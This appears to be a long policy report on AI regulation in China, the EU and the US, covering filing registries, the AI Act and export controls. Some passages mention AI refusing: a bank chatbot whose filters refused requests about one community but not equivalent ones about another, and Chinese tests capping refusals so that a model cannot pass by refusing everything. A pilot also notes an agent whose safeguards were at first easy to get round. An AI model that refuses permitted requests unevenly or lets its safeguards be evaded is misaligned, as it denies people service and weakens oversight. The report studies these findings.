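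The second rule began with face swaps. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another in a clip from a television drama, and that August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese app store. The CAC first issued a short, vague rule, then in 2022 a full one on "deep synthesis". The term came from the technology company Tencent, which disliked the word "deepfake" and had published a report on the many harmless uses of AI-generated media. Regulators adopted the term and a similarly wide definition, which covers AI-written text and image enhancement. Sheehan suspects that the report partly backfired by encouraging a broad rule, although regulators may have planned one anyway.

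Deep synthesis providers had to file with the same registry as recommendation algorithm providers and carry out the same kind of security assessment. They also had to label content that might mislead people, register users under their real names and remind them to get consent before editing someone's face or voice.

### Rules for chatbots

The CAC completed the deep synthesis rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule already covered software that writes text, but officials decided that it was not enough. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, gives two reasons: labels make more sense for fake video than for a chatbot's answers, and the rule applied only to services that companies provide over the internet. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI that covered almost the same products and added duties on training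 data and accuracy. The final version, released in July, directs providers to the filing procedure in the recommendation rule.

The labelling measures of March 2025 expand the brief labelling clauses in the deep synthesis rule. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find, so the duties now reach companies that don't generate content themselves. Checking for the hidden label works for pictures and video as long as the file stays intact, but it works less well for text, because copying a chatbot's answer into a message leaves the metadata behind.

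The newest rule concerns AI companions. The public had come to worry about emotional dependence and manipulation, especially of children and older people, and the earlier rules gave only limited guidance on these risks, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The CAC's draft of December 2025 covered any product that simulates a human personality and "engage[s] in emotional interactions", in Chambers' translation. Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, for the state-run China Daily, that the final text covers only "sustained" emotional interaction. That leaves out customer-service bots, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

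| Rule | Issued | In force | Taken from earlier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | March 2022 | Intervention in lists of hot topics, from a 2019 rule on online content |
| Deep synthesis | November 2022 | January 2023 | Registry filing and security assessment |
| Generative AI | July 2023 | August 2023 | Registry filing, security assessment and labels |
| Labelling | March 2025 | September 2025 | Labels, now in much more detail |
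| Human-like interactive AI | April 2026 | July 2026 | Security assessment, now repeated as the service grows |

Under the last rule, a company must report its assessment to the provincial cyberspace office before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The second assessment makes sense for companion apps because dependence shows up only after people have used a product for some time.

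### What companies file

The algorithm registry has been part of the system from the start. Chinese authorities have long required people to register construction projects, books, websites and other things. The algorithm registry may also have had a foreign model. While the CAC was consulting on the recommendation rule, one expert pointed it to New York City's directory of the algorithms city agencies use. That directory lets residents see how their government makes decisions, whereas the Chinese registry gives the government information about private companies and gives citizens much less.

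Companies had to file within ten working days of launch if their algorithm had "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". The CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the public pages contained almost no detail. The social network Weibo, for example, gave an explanation of its hot search list that an outsider could have guessed. It said it adds up search, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient".

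The registry's user manual showed that officials receive more than this. Companies had to name each training dataset and its source, state whether the inputs included biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They did not have to hand over the algorithm or its code.

The procedure has grown since then. The deep synthesis rule created a separate filing for companies that supply technology to others, so Baidu filed its Ernie model once for its public app and again for its business customers. The larger change came in 2023, when the CAC set up a second track for generative models. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced the procedure together from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The old filing had become mostly a formality. On the new track,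 a company submits

- a security self-assessment
- its service agreement with users
- its rules for annotating training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also gives accounts to officials, or outside agencies working for them, so they can question the model before the public does. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again.

None of this is in the text of the 2023 rule, which only repeats the old filing duty. Officials turned a register of products already on the market into a test that products must pass before release, which is a case of conversion. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of the lawyers said.

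Apps that call a model someone else has already filed follow a lighter third track. They register with a local office and must show users the model's name and filing number. This is one of the better answers to the supply-chain problem in any of these cases, because officials examine the model once, its developer answers the questions about training data, and a small company that builds a tutoring app on it only has to identify which model it uses.

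Filings have grown quickly, from about 190 generative services by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025, plus 435 registered apps. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 services and 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services added in September and October included three that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction. Filing of on-phone AI had begun in July with seven services, including Apple Intelligence, according to 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Filing these services closes some of the gap that the deep synthesis rule had left for offline software.

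In September and October the CAC was accepting more than two services a day. In 2024, when it had accepted fewer than 200 in total, a lawyer said that it was struggling to keep up and might reserve the thorough procedure for high-risk models. Officials may have become more efficient since then, or they may be looking less closely. Providers are also supposed to file changes to existing services, but only one of more than 1,100 existing filings changed in those two months, which is hard to explain because companies update their models far more often than that. New York City's yearly hiring audits have a similar weakness. The CAC may partly make up for it, because its officials seem to stay in contact with providers after launch.

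### One chatbot, several rules

If a Chinese company builds a companion app on its own language model, the app counts as both deep synthesis and generative AI because it generates text and speech, and it must carry labels. If the app holds sustained emotional conversations, the company also needs the assessments for human-like services. If it recommends videos, the recommendation rule applies too. Sheehan reported in 2023 that some companies had already made more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it.

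Overlap of this kind costs companies money but does little harm to oversight if the duties agree. Uncertainty about who owes those duties does more harm. The generative AI rule classes both model developers and app makers as "providers" and requires transparency from both. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* objects that a developer may keep details of its model secret, leaving the app maker unable to comply, or may use its contracts to push responsibility onto customers. The rule also treats developers who release their models for anyone to download the same as other developers.

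The newest rule has the same problem. The Chinese academics 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise it for defining its concepts loosely and leaving unclear whom it regulates. They propose adding a list of examples to the definition and separating the duties of direct and indirect providers. A list would help with general assistants like the algebra student's, because the word "sustained" does not settle whether hers counts as a companion.

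Companies also cannot easily predict what officials will do. Scholars disagree about whether China licenses chatbots. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, writes that many firms merely register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan thinks the process works more like licensing, because officials withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The evidence from 2024 supports Sheehan's view for public chatbots, while Zhang's description fits apps built on filed models quite well.

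The lawyers contradicted one another on basic points. Some said a company starts the second track itself, and others said it waits for the CAC to ask. Provincial offices may test models or only forward the documents to Beijing. A company never formally fails, so it receives no decision to contest and can spend a long time adjusting and resubmitting. Such discretion lets a regulator adapt quickly to a new product, but it also means that one company learns little from what happened to another three months earlier.

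### Does repetition build competence?

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the best-known case for the Chinese method. Sheehan argues that a narrow rule forces officials to build a tool, such as the registry, which they can reuse in the next rule with little extra work. Meeting companies about their filings shows officials the gaps in their knowledge, which they can fill by training or hiring people. If a rule turns out to be flawed, they issue another. With enough tools and experience, the government can write a general AI law.

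CAC officials started with little technical understanding. When they first met ByteDance about its filings, the company's staff had to explain their algorithms with metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan thought such meetings were awkward but probably necessary.

The revision of the generative AI rule is some evidence that China's regulators learned. The April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. It would also have given companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version calls on companies to be more transparent and to reduce harmful false information, accepts other ways of filtering such content, and exempts research and services that are not open to the public. Regulators removed duties that did not fit general-purpose models before anyone had to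 meet them. Connecticut's legislators, by contrast, kept a nearly absolute duty in their chatbot law.

But the CAC is unlikely to have learned this from enforcing its earlier rules, since the deep synthesis rule had been in force for only three months when the draft appeared. The corrections came from scholars and companies during the consultation, and from a government anxious not to fall behind the United States in AI. Some were presumably the result of lobbying, though they were still right. They show that the CAC can take advice, which is useful but a different skill from finding faults in a product.

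The work of the technical bodies is better evidence for Sheehan's argument. In 2019, before writing either of the first two rules, the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee ran workshops with academics and companies, collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes, and drafted technical requirements for news recommendation. In September 2023, the alliance started a committee on AI safety and security under the same director, so some of the experience carried over.

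A month later a standards body drafted tests for generative models. Less than 4% of any training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90% of answers to sensitive questions had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse them all. Officials can judge a chatbot's answers without knowing how the model produced them, so in this respect tests like these suit chatbots better than the American guidance on bank models did.

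But the tests are mainly about content. The lawyers all expected officials to concentrate on it, and the questions in the draft standard covered ideology and politics as well as race and gender. The generative AI rule also bans discrimination, but Asia Society found that companies audited themselves for it and no outside party had to check. The CAC has therefore gained most of its competence in the work it was already doing before AI. It could one day use its power to keep models off the market against other dangers, such as help with weapons, but only if its testers learn to look for them. The human-like AI rule will test sooner whether the CAC can look beyond content, because a chatbot can make someone dependent on it without producing anything forbidden.

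### The official account and the outside one

Chinese official media describe the method as careful and balanced. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, lists the aims of the latest rule as healthy development, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to combine "inclusive and prudent yet agile governance" with lower costs for companies. These statements describe aims and include no report of whether an earlier rule worked.

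Outside researchers see a more reactive process. In a DigiChina *Forum* discussion of China's latest five-year plan, one contributor argues that the state tolerates uncertainty until a problem becomes highly visible and politically salient, and that its sudden interventions can then frighten investors. The two accounts differ most clearly over the first deepfake rule, which came out about two months after the uproar over Zao. An analysis on the CAC's own website praised the agency for answering the urgent demands of the masses. Sheehan says the rule was probably a slapdash response, so vague that the CAC soon needed another. But Sheehan thinks the apparent haphazardness is often deliberate, because it lets regulators see which measures work and strengthen those.

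Outsiders have little evidence of how often the CAC refuses filings, because it publishes only the successful ones. In May 2024 the news site 36kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had filed, but 60 of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have wanted to launch a model.

The available enforcement figures are large but uninformative. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in July 2026 the authorities announced that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The product count is more than six times the number of services and apps on the CAC's lists three months later. Either many products operate outside the registry or the campaign counted something else. The totals also do not show which rules the products had broken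 or whether officials judged them correctly.

Sheehan notes that the rules give Chinese citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state. While officials were writing protections for delivery riders, police were detaining people who organised the riders' strikes.

### The general law

Sheehan also predicted that the narrow rules would prepare the way for a general AI law. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing one that year, and several observers expected a first draft in late 2024. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the head of the national legislature promised only more research on the subject. In its plan for 2026, translated by National Law Review, the State Council said that work on comprehensive legislation would speed up, and the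 state planning commission repeated the promise in July. On 4 November Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

Chambers' Chinese lawyers think that legislators have moved away from a single statute and towards fitting AI into existing law. If so, the narrow rules may have made a general law less urgent, because officials can already add a category whenever a new product worries them. A general law would also have to cover medicine, factories and vehicles. A registry built for news feeds and chatbots is less useful there, and other ministries might not let the CAC take the lead.

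## The EU AI Act's list of uses and its chapter on general-purpose models

Whereas Chinese officials write another rule whenever a new kind of product worries them, the European Union put most of its rules into one statute, the AI Act, with a procedure for adding new uses later. So far legislators have expanded the Act in other ways. They added a chapter on general-purpose models before passing the bill, and in 2026 they banned software that makes fake nudes. They also delayed the Act's main duties before any company had to comply.

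### Duties that depend on intended purpose

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act follows EU product safety law, which covers goods such as medical devices. Before selling a product, manufacturers show that it meets certain requirements, usually by following technical standards. National authorities then monitor the market. The AI Act uses this method to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and applies one set of requirements across many sectors.

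A company's obligations depend on its system's "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, defines this as the use the provider has in mind, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Software sold for judging job candidates is high-risk, but the same code sold to a magazine for ranking short stories would not be.

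The Act defines high-risk systems in two lists. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and secure. For nearly all Annex III uses, providers certify their own compliance. National authorities can later demand the documents and even the code, and can order a company to correct a system or take it off the market.

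### Adding a use under Article 7

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a full legislative procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Amendments to Annex III*, a new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas, and its risk must equal or exceed that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, the system's intended purpose and how widely people use it or are likely to.

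Annex III includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car insurance. To add car insurance under Article 7, the Commission would have to treat it as an essential service and show that the risk is at least as great as that of the listed uses. Colorado's regulator extended its rules to car insurers without making that comparison. The Commission probably could not use Article 7 to add companion chatbots, because none of Annex III's eight areas covers emotional relationships.

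The two conditions make the Commission justify each extension, which is a strength. But they concern only how dangerous the new use is, not whether the Act's duties would suit it, and Article 7 gives the Commission no power to change the duties when it adds a use to the list.

There is no public sign that the Commission has added a use this way. According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 7 will apply from December 2027, along with the other rules for Annex III systems. The Commission must already review Annex III and the Act's list of banned practices every year. It has adopted its first report under this duty, but it had to assess Annex III before companies had begun to comply with the high-risk rules, so it could not draw on experience of enforcing them.

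### When a customer becomes the provider

Suppose a firm subscribes to a general assistant that its maker sells for writing and research. A personnel manager has the assistant score every CV from 1 to 10, and the firm builds the scores into its hiring process. The maker never intended this use, so its product was not high-risk. But under Article 25, as Wang and colleagues point out, a deployer that changes a system's purpose can become its provider in law. The firm now has the duties of a company that makes hiring software. If the maker had advertised the assistant for screening applicants, it would have been the provider from the start.

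The firm can meet some of these duties by keeping logs, making a recruiter responsible for each decision and comparing the scores with recruiters' own judgements. But it cannot check the maker's training data, and it can describe the model's design only if the maker helps. Article 25, in its 2024 text, requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless that provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. By including such a ban in its terms of use, the maker can therefore withhold documents that the firm needs to meet its duties.

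Colorado's 2026 act also lets a model maker avoid duties by forbidding a use, but it requires much less of the customer, mainly notices and human review. An advantage of the EU's approach is that somebody is always responsible for the system. Wang and colleagues think oversight can work on that basis, but warn that the boundaries between companies are becoming hard to draw. For the firm in the example, the cheapest way to comply would be to stop using the assistant for hiring. That may be the right result, but the firm would have reached it without testing whether the scores were fair.

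People can also disagree about whether a few lines of instructions change a system's purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, published in May 2026, cover intended purpose and AI agents, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

### A separate chapter for general-purpose models

Product safety law assumes that a product has a specific purpose, which general-purpose models lack. Lewis and colleagues describe how powerful models risked falling outside the Act while legislators were still debating it. A developer could truthfully say that its model was for generating text, a use on none of the Act's lists. If legislators had instead declared every such model high-risk, each developer would have had to assess its model for hiring, policing, border control and every other listed use.

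The final Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter. It defines them as models that show "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Some of these models pose "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger to public health, safety or society that arises from their most advanced capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold.

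The Commission's guidelines add a lower figure to help decide which models count as general-purpose in the first place.

| Training computation | Usual status | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 operations | Not general-purpose | None under this chapter |
| Over 10^23, and the model generates language | General-purpose | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
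| Over 10^25 | General-purpose, presumed to pose systemic risk | All of these, plus evaluating the model, reducing its risks, securing it and reporting serious incidents |

This arrangement removes the worst mismatch, because a developer need not predict every use of its model. It also gives the company that adapts a model some of the information it lacks in the hiring example. But that information must be useful for hiring, and general documentation does not show how well a model ranks CVs.

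The 10^25 threshold probably matters more in practice than the word "presume" suggests, because it gives officials with limited staff a clear place to start. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that the Act's definition leaves basic cases unclear, such as whether OpenAI's older GPT-2 and GPT-3 models count as general-purpose. But reasoning models such as o1 also gain from computation after training, and Caputo thinks the Act's phrase "used for training" may not cover this later computation.

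### A biology model outside the definition

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A scientist supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. It could help to design vaccines, and perhaps biological weapons. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3's developer nevertheless seems to have no meaningful duties under the Act.

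The Act's text is ambiguous about whether ESM3, a protein model, counts as general-purpose. Under one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, a model is treated as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on large amounts of data with self-supervision. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. However, the examples in the next recital involve text, audio, images or video, not proteins. ESM3 can do several different things, but all of them are within biology.

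Under the Commission's guidelines, the chapter on general-purpose models does not cover ESM3. The Commission expects a general-purpose model to generate language because, in its view, no other kind of output gives a model such wide abilities. It also lists models of "physical systems" as examples that fall outside the definition.

This decision also excludes ESM3 from the rules on systemic risk, because the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model. Yet legislators were clearly thinking about biological weapons, since another recital mentions lower barriers to developing weapons and the criteria for designation mention biological sequences. A definition written to bring chatbots into the Act leaves out a specialised model that raises one of the dangers the chapter was meant to address.

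The size of that danger is uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgements subjective and note that other researchers think current biology tools add little to the real risk. This uncertainty is a good reason to impose a duty to assess the risk, which would be the main requirement of designation.

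There is also a problem with their figures. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations as the training computation of the smallest ESM3, well above the guidelines' lower figure. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens, or small units of data, in its training, and then by six. For 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the result is

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

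This is less than a hundredth of the stated figure, which fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, far better. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the developer offers the larger ones only through its own service, with safety filters. If the Commission dropped the language test and kept the 10^23 figure, the remaining test would probably cover only the largest version and miss the one that people can run without filters.

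Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "generality" and then revise its guidelines. Neither step would need new legislation. Amending the Act would take longer, but would let the Commission designate any model that meets the danger criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. Amendment is the better solution because it does not depend on calling a protein model general. The EU could also add such models to its export controls or to its planned law on biotechnology.

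### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The new date for AI in Annex I products is 2 August 2028. The Commission wanted to make the delay conditional, but Parliament and the Council of member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

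One reason for the delay was that neither the classification guidelines nor the technical standards were ready, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. The Act's requirements are general, so companies need standards to know, for example, what counts as adequate accuracy. Without standards, many companies would have produced documents without knowing whether those documents were sufficient. Colorado's insurance regulator faced a similar choice when it had no test for discrimination, and it kept its other requirements for insurers in force. The EU postponed the whole set of duties, including inexpensive ones, such as keeping logs, that did not need to wait for a standard.

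The amendment also narrowed the Act's direct scope by moving machinery to the part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. This leaves safety requirements for AI in machines mainly to machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* attributes the move to possible overlap between the two laws. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply to those products.

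At the same time, legislators added two bans to the list of prohibited practices, which the Commission cannot extend under Article 7. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), advises companies to check their image tools for intended use, foreseeable misuse and safeguards. A company that makes a general image generator for advertising agencies therefore cannot rely on the tool's stated purpose alone.

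Someone can make a fake nude in seconds, and it may have spread by the time the victim complains. Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules on uses, but they suggested fake nudes as a case where rules on the technology might make sense, such as requiring image generators to have filters. They conceded that users can still get round the filters.

### What the EU has learned before enforcement

Legislators expected to revise the Act as officials and companies gained experience. Besides the yearly reviews, the Act requires every member state to set up at least one "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which a company tests its system under an authority's supervision. The company and the authority can then report what they learn. The 2026 amendment postponed the deadline for setting up sandboxes by a year, to August 2027.

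*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some legal uncertainty is necessary for this learning. Suppose a start-up builds recruitment software and the law says only that it must be fair. Its engineers and the authority's lawyers have to work out what to measure, and their answer may help the next company. If a standard fixed the measure too early, a wrong choice might go unnoticed. This is a good argument for trying several tests before choosing one, but a small company could still be penalised for guessing wrongly. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that the uncertainty must stay within reasonable bounds, and find that the technical tools for sandboxes are still underdeveloped.

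Two pilots show such learning in practice. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at the Commission's AI Office, describes tests of a chatbot that answers questions for customers of a Luxembourg bank. The researchers began with seven customer characteristics, such as country of origin, and expanded the list to eleven after working with the bank's customer service staff. The staff then sketched more than a hundred questions in English, French and German. In thousands of runs, the researchers found no open discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filters blocked some requests that mentioned one community and allowed equivalent requests about another. The bank decided to reduce these refusals, which New York City's hiring audit would not have detected.

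The other pilot imitated a sandbox, with legal experts playing the national authority. An Italian start-up submitted an AI agent that helps companies assess risks to personal data. The agent performed very differently in English, Italian and French, and was at first vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards. The company had to pay for all the computing, which limited the number of tests, and no data protection expert was available to say which answers were correct. A national authority could address the computing costs and the lack of an expert before it opens a real sandbox.

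These findings about two systems are useful, but Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved their method improved the results. Because of the delay, there is also no mature evidence from high-risk systems yet. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found little evidence that benefits to the participating firms led to better regulation.

Many authorities also have to share lessons with each other. In Ireland alone, Lewis and colleagues counted ten agencies and departments that supervise markets under twenty of the Annex I product laws, and nine bodies that protect fundamental rights. They thought it unclear how the authorities for Annex III would coordinate across the EU. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, which may help.

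### Rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions

Other governments have mostly extended existing rules and institutions to general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen countries, ranging from France, Britain and Japan to Kenya and Peru. The researchers count none of the twenty as home to a frontier developer. Five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

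The 101 documents contained 382 provisions, of which only 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil had more than half of those 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. Only five of the twenty binding documents defined general-purpose AI or something similar, such as generative AI.

The institutions are mostly borrowed too, since 113 of 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI existed before they took on that role. Governments created the other 31 specifically for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill. In most places, then, the bodies able to evaluate a model have no power to make its developer change it.

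Relying on an existing regulator has clear advantages, especially in finance. A bank is likely to follow its supervisor's guidance even if it is not legally binding, because the supervisor will ask about it at the next meeting. But the old conditions for action often remain. If a country's only reporting duty covers data breaches, service outages and suspicious payments, firms need not report a dangerous model failure that causes none of these. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority avoided part of this problem by telling firms to use the existing reporting channel for suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

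South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the study that uses a computing threshold to impose binding duties. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be among the most advanced and pose a severe risk. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not subject to these duties in South Korea. Even in the EU, the most detailed instructions for developers are in a voluntary code of practice. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to extend that code to every developer.

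Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. They recorded what documents require, not what regulators do, and counted one provision per section, whether its duty was strict or trivial. They also based their categories partly on the EU's Act, which they acknowledge helps the EU look thorough. The counts are still good evidence that most of these governments have extended old arrangements without adding much legal force.

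### Uses, models or companies

Wang and colleagues recommend regulating what people do with AI and what results from it. Rules on a technique encourage companies to switch to another one. EU law on genetically modified crops, for example, targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, so some seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks. A rule on the properties of the crop would have covered plants made by either method.

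The best objection to regulating uses is that it can come too late. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it has that ability before anybody builds a product with it, and every product may inherit it. Schwab and colleagues found 90 prohibitions that target a use and only 24 that target a capability. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but has to wait for somebody to break a rule on use. Besides their last-resort exception for catastrophic harm, Wang and colleagues would protect the physical steps of making a weapon, for example by screening orders for dangerous biological materials. These protections would work whatever model the attacker used, including ESM3, unless, as they note, AI made it possible to build a weapon from materials that nobody screens.

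Rules that regulate models by capability place the duty on the party that can change the model, and they apply before release. But capability is hard to measure. Computing power is easy to count but is an imperfect guide to danger, and a verbal description such as "significant generality" left it unclear whether ESM3 was covered. Direct tests would be better, but none of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected specifies the level of capability at which it takes effect.

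Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this measurement by regulating the largest developers as companies. Supervision would then continue when a company changed its training method, and could cover its security and its internal use of models. The EU may already do something similar in practice. Caputo suspects that regulators implicitly rely on knowing the few leading companies, so the Commission can decide that each new OpenAI model is covered.

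A law based on company size works only while a few large companies develop all the dangerous models. Caputo expected more developers to reach the frontier if progress depended less on enormous training runs. ESM3 is already an example of the problem, since a company that makes only biology models may never reach the spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Such a law would need a way to designate a dangerous specialised model from a small developer, which the present Act also lacks.

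## American export controls, from chips to access to models

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission single out a dangerous general-purpose model and impose duties on its developer. Congress has given no American agency a comparable power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless issued an order that took two of the most advanced models off the market for nearly three weeks. The department relied on export law, which Congress wrote to control what leaves the country, although the models never left American servers.

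### Licences for things that cross borders

Governments control exports of goods, software and technical knowledge with both military and civilian uses to keep them from adversaries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations. A company must get a licence before it sends a controlled item to certain countries or buyers. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the system assumes an item moves from one jurisdiction to another.

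US export regulations count any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a worker at an Ohio factory shows the controlled design of an engine part to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, for example, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to India. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* An Indian engineer with a green card could therefore see the design without a licence.

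BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can also write privately to a single company to say that a transaction now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is-informed letter", and it takes effect without public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and broader public restrictions have often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The method makes sense when a company is about to ship something to a buyer that worries the government and a published rule would come too late.

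### From chips to weights

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced computing chips to China, and tightened the restrictions a year later. Chips suit export controls well because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a seller can usually find out who is buying.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS extended the controls to model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, no company could send the weights of models above a computing threshold to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in the most trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes.

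Model weights are a file that can be copied abroad, so requiring a licence to export them is a fairly natural extension of requiring one to export chips. But the rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single Chinese customer, but not to publish them to the whole world, China included.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". BIS never enforced it. Thirteen months after the announcement, the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, used a letter to impose a much broader control on two models.

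| Date | What needed a licence | How Commerce imposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced chips bound for China | Published rule | Tightened in 2023 and again in 2026 |
| January 2025 | Weights of the most powerful models, unless public | Published rule | Never enforced, then rescinded |
| 12 June 2026 | Any foreign person's access to two named models | Private letter to one company | Withdrawn on 30 June |
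| November 2026 | Chips for foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies | Published rule, with comments afterwards | In force |

### Nineteen days in June

The immediate background was an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave agencies sixty days to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials would help to choose. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The order stated that nothing in the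 section setting out this process authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

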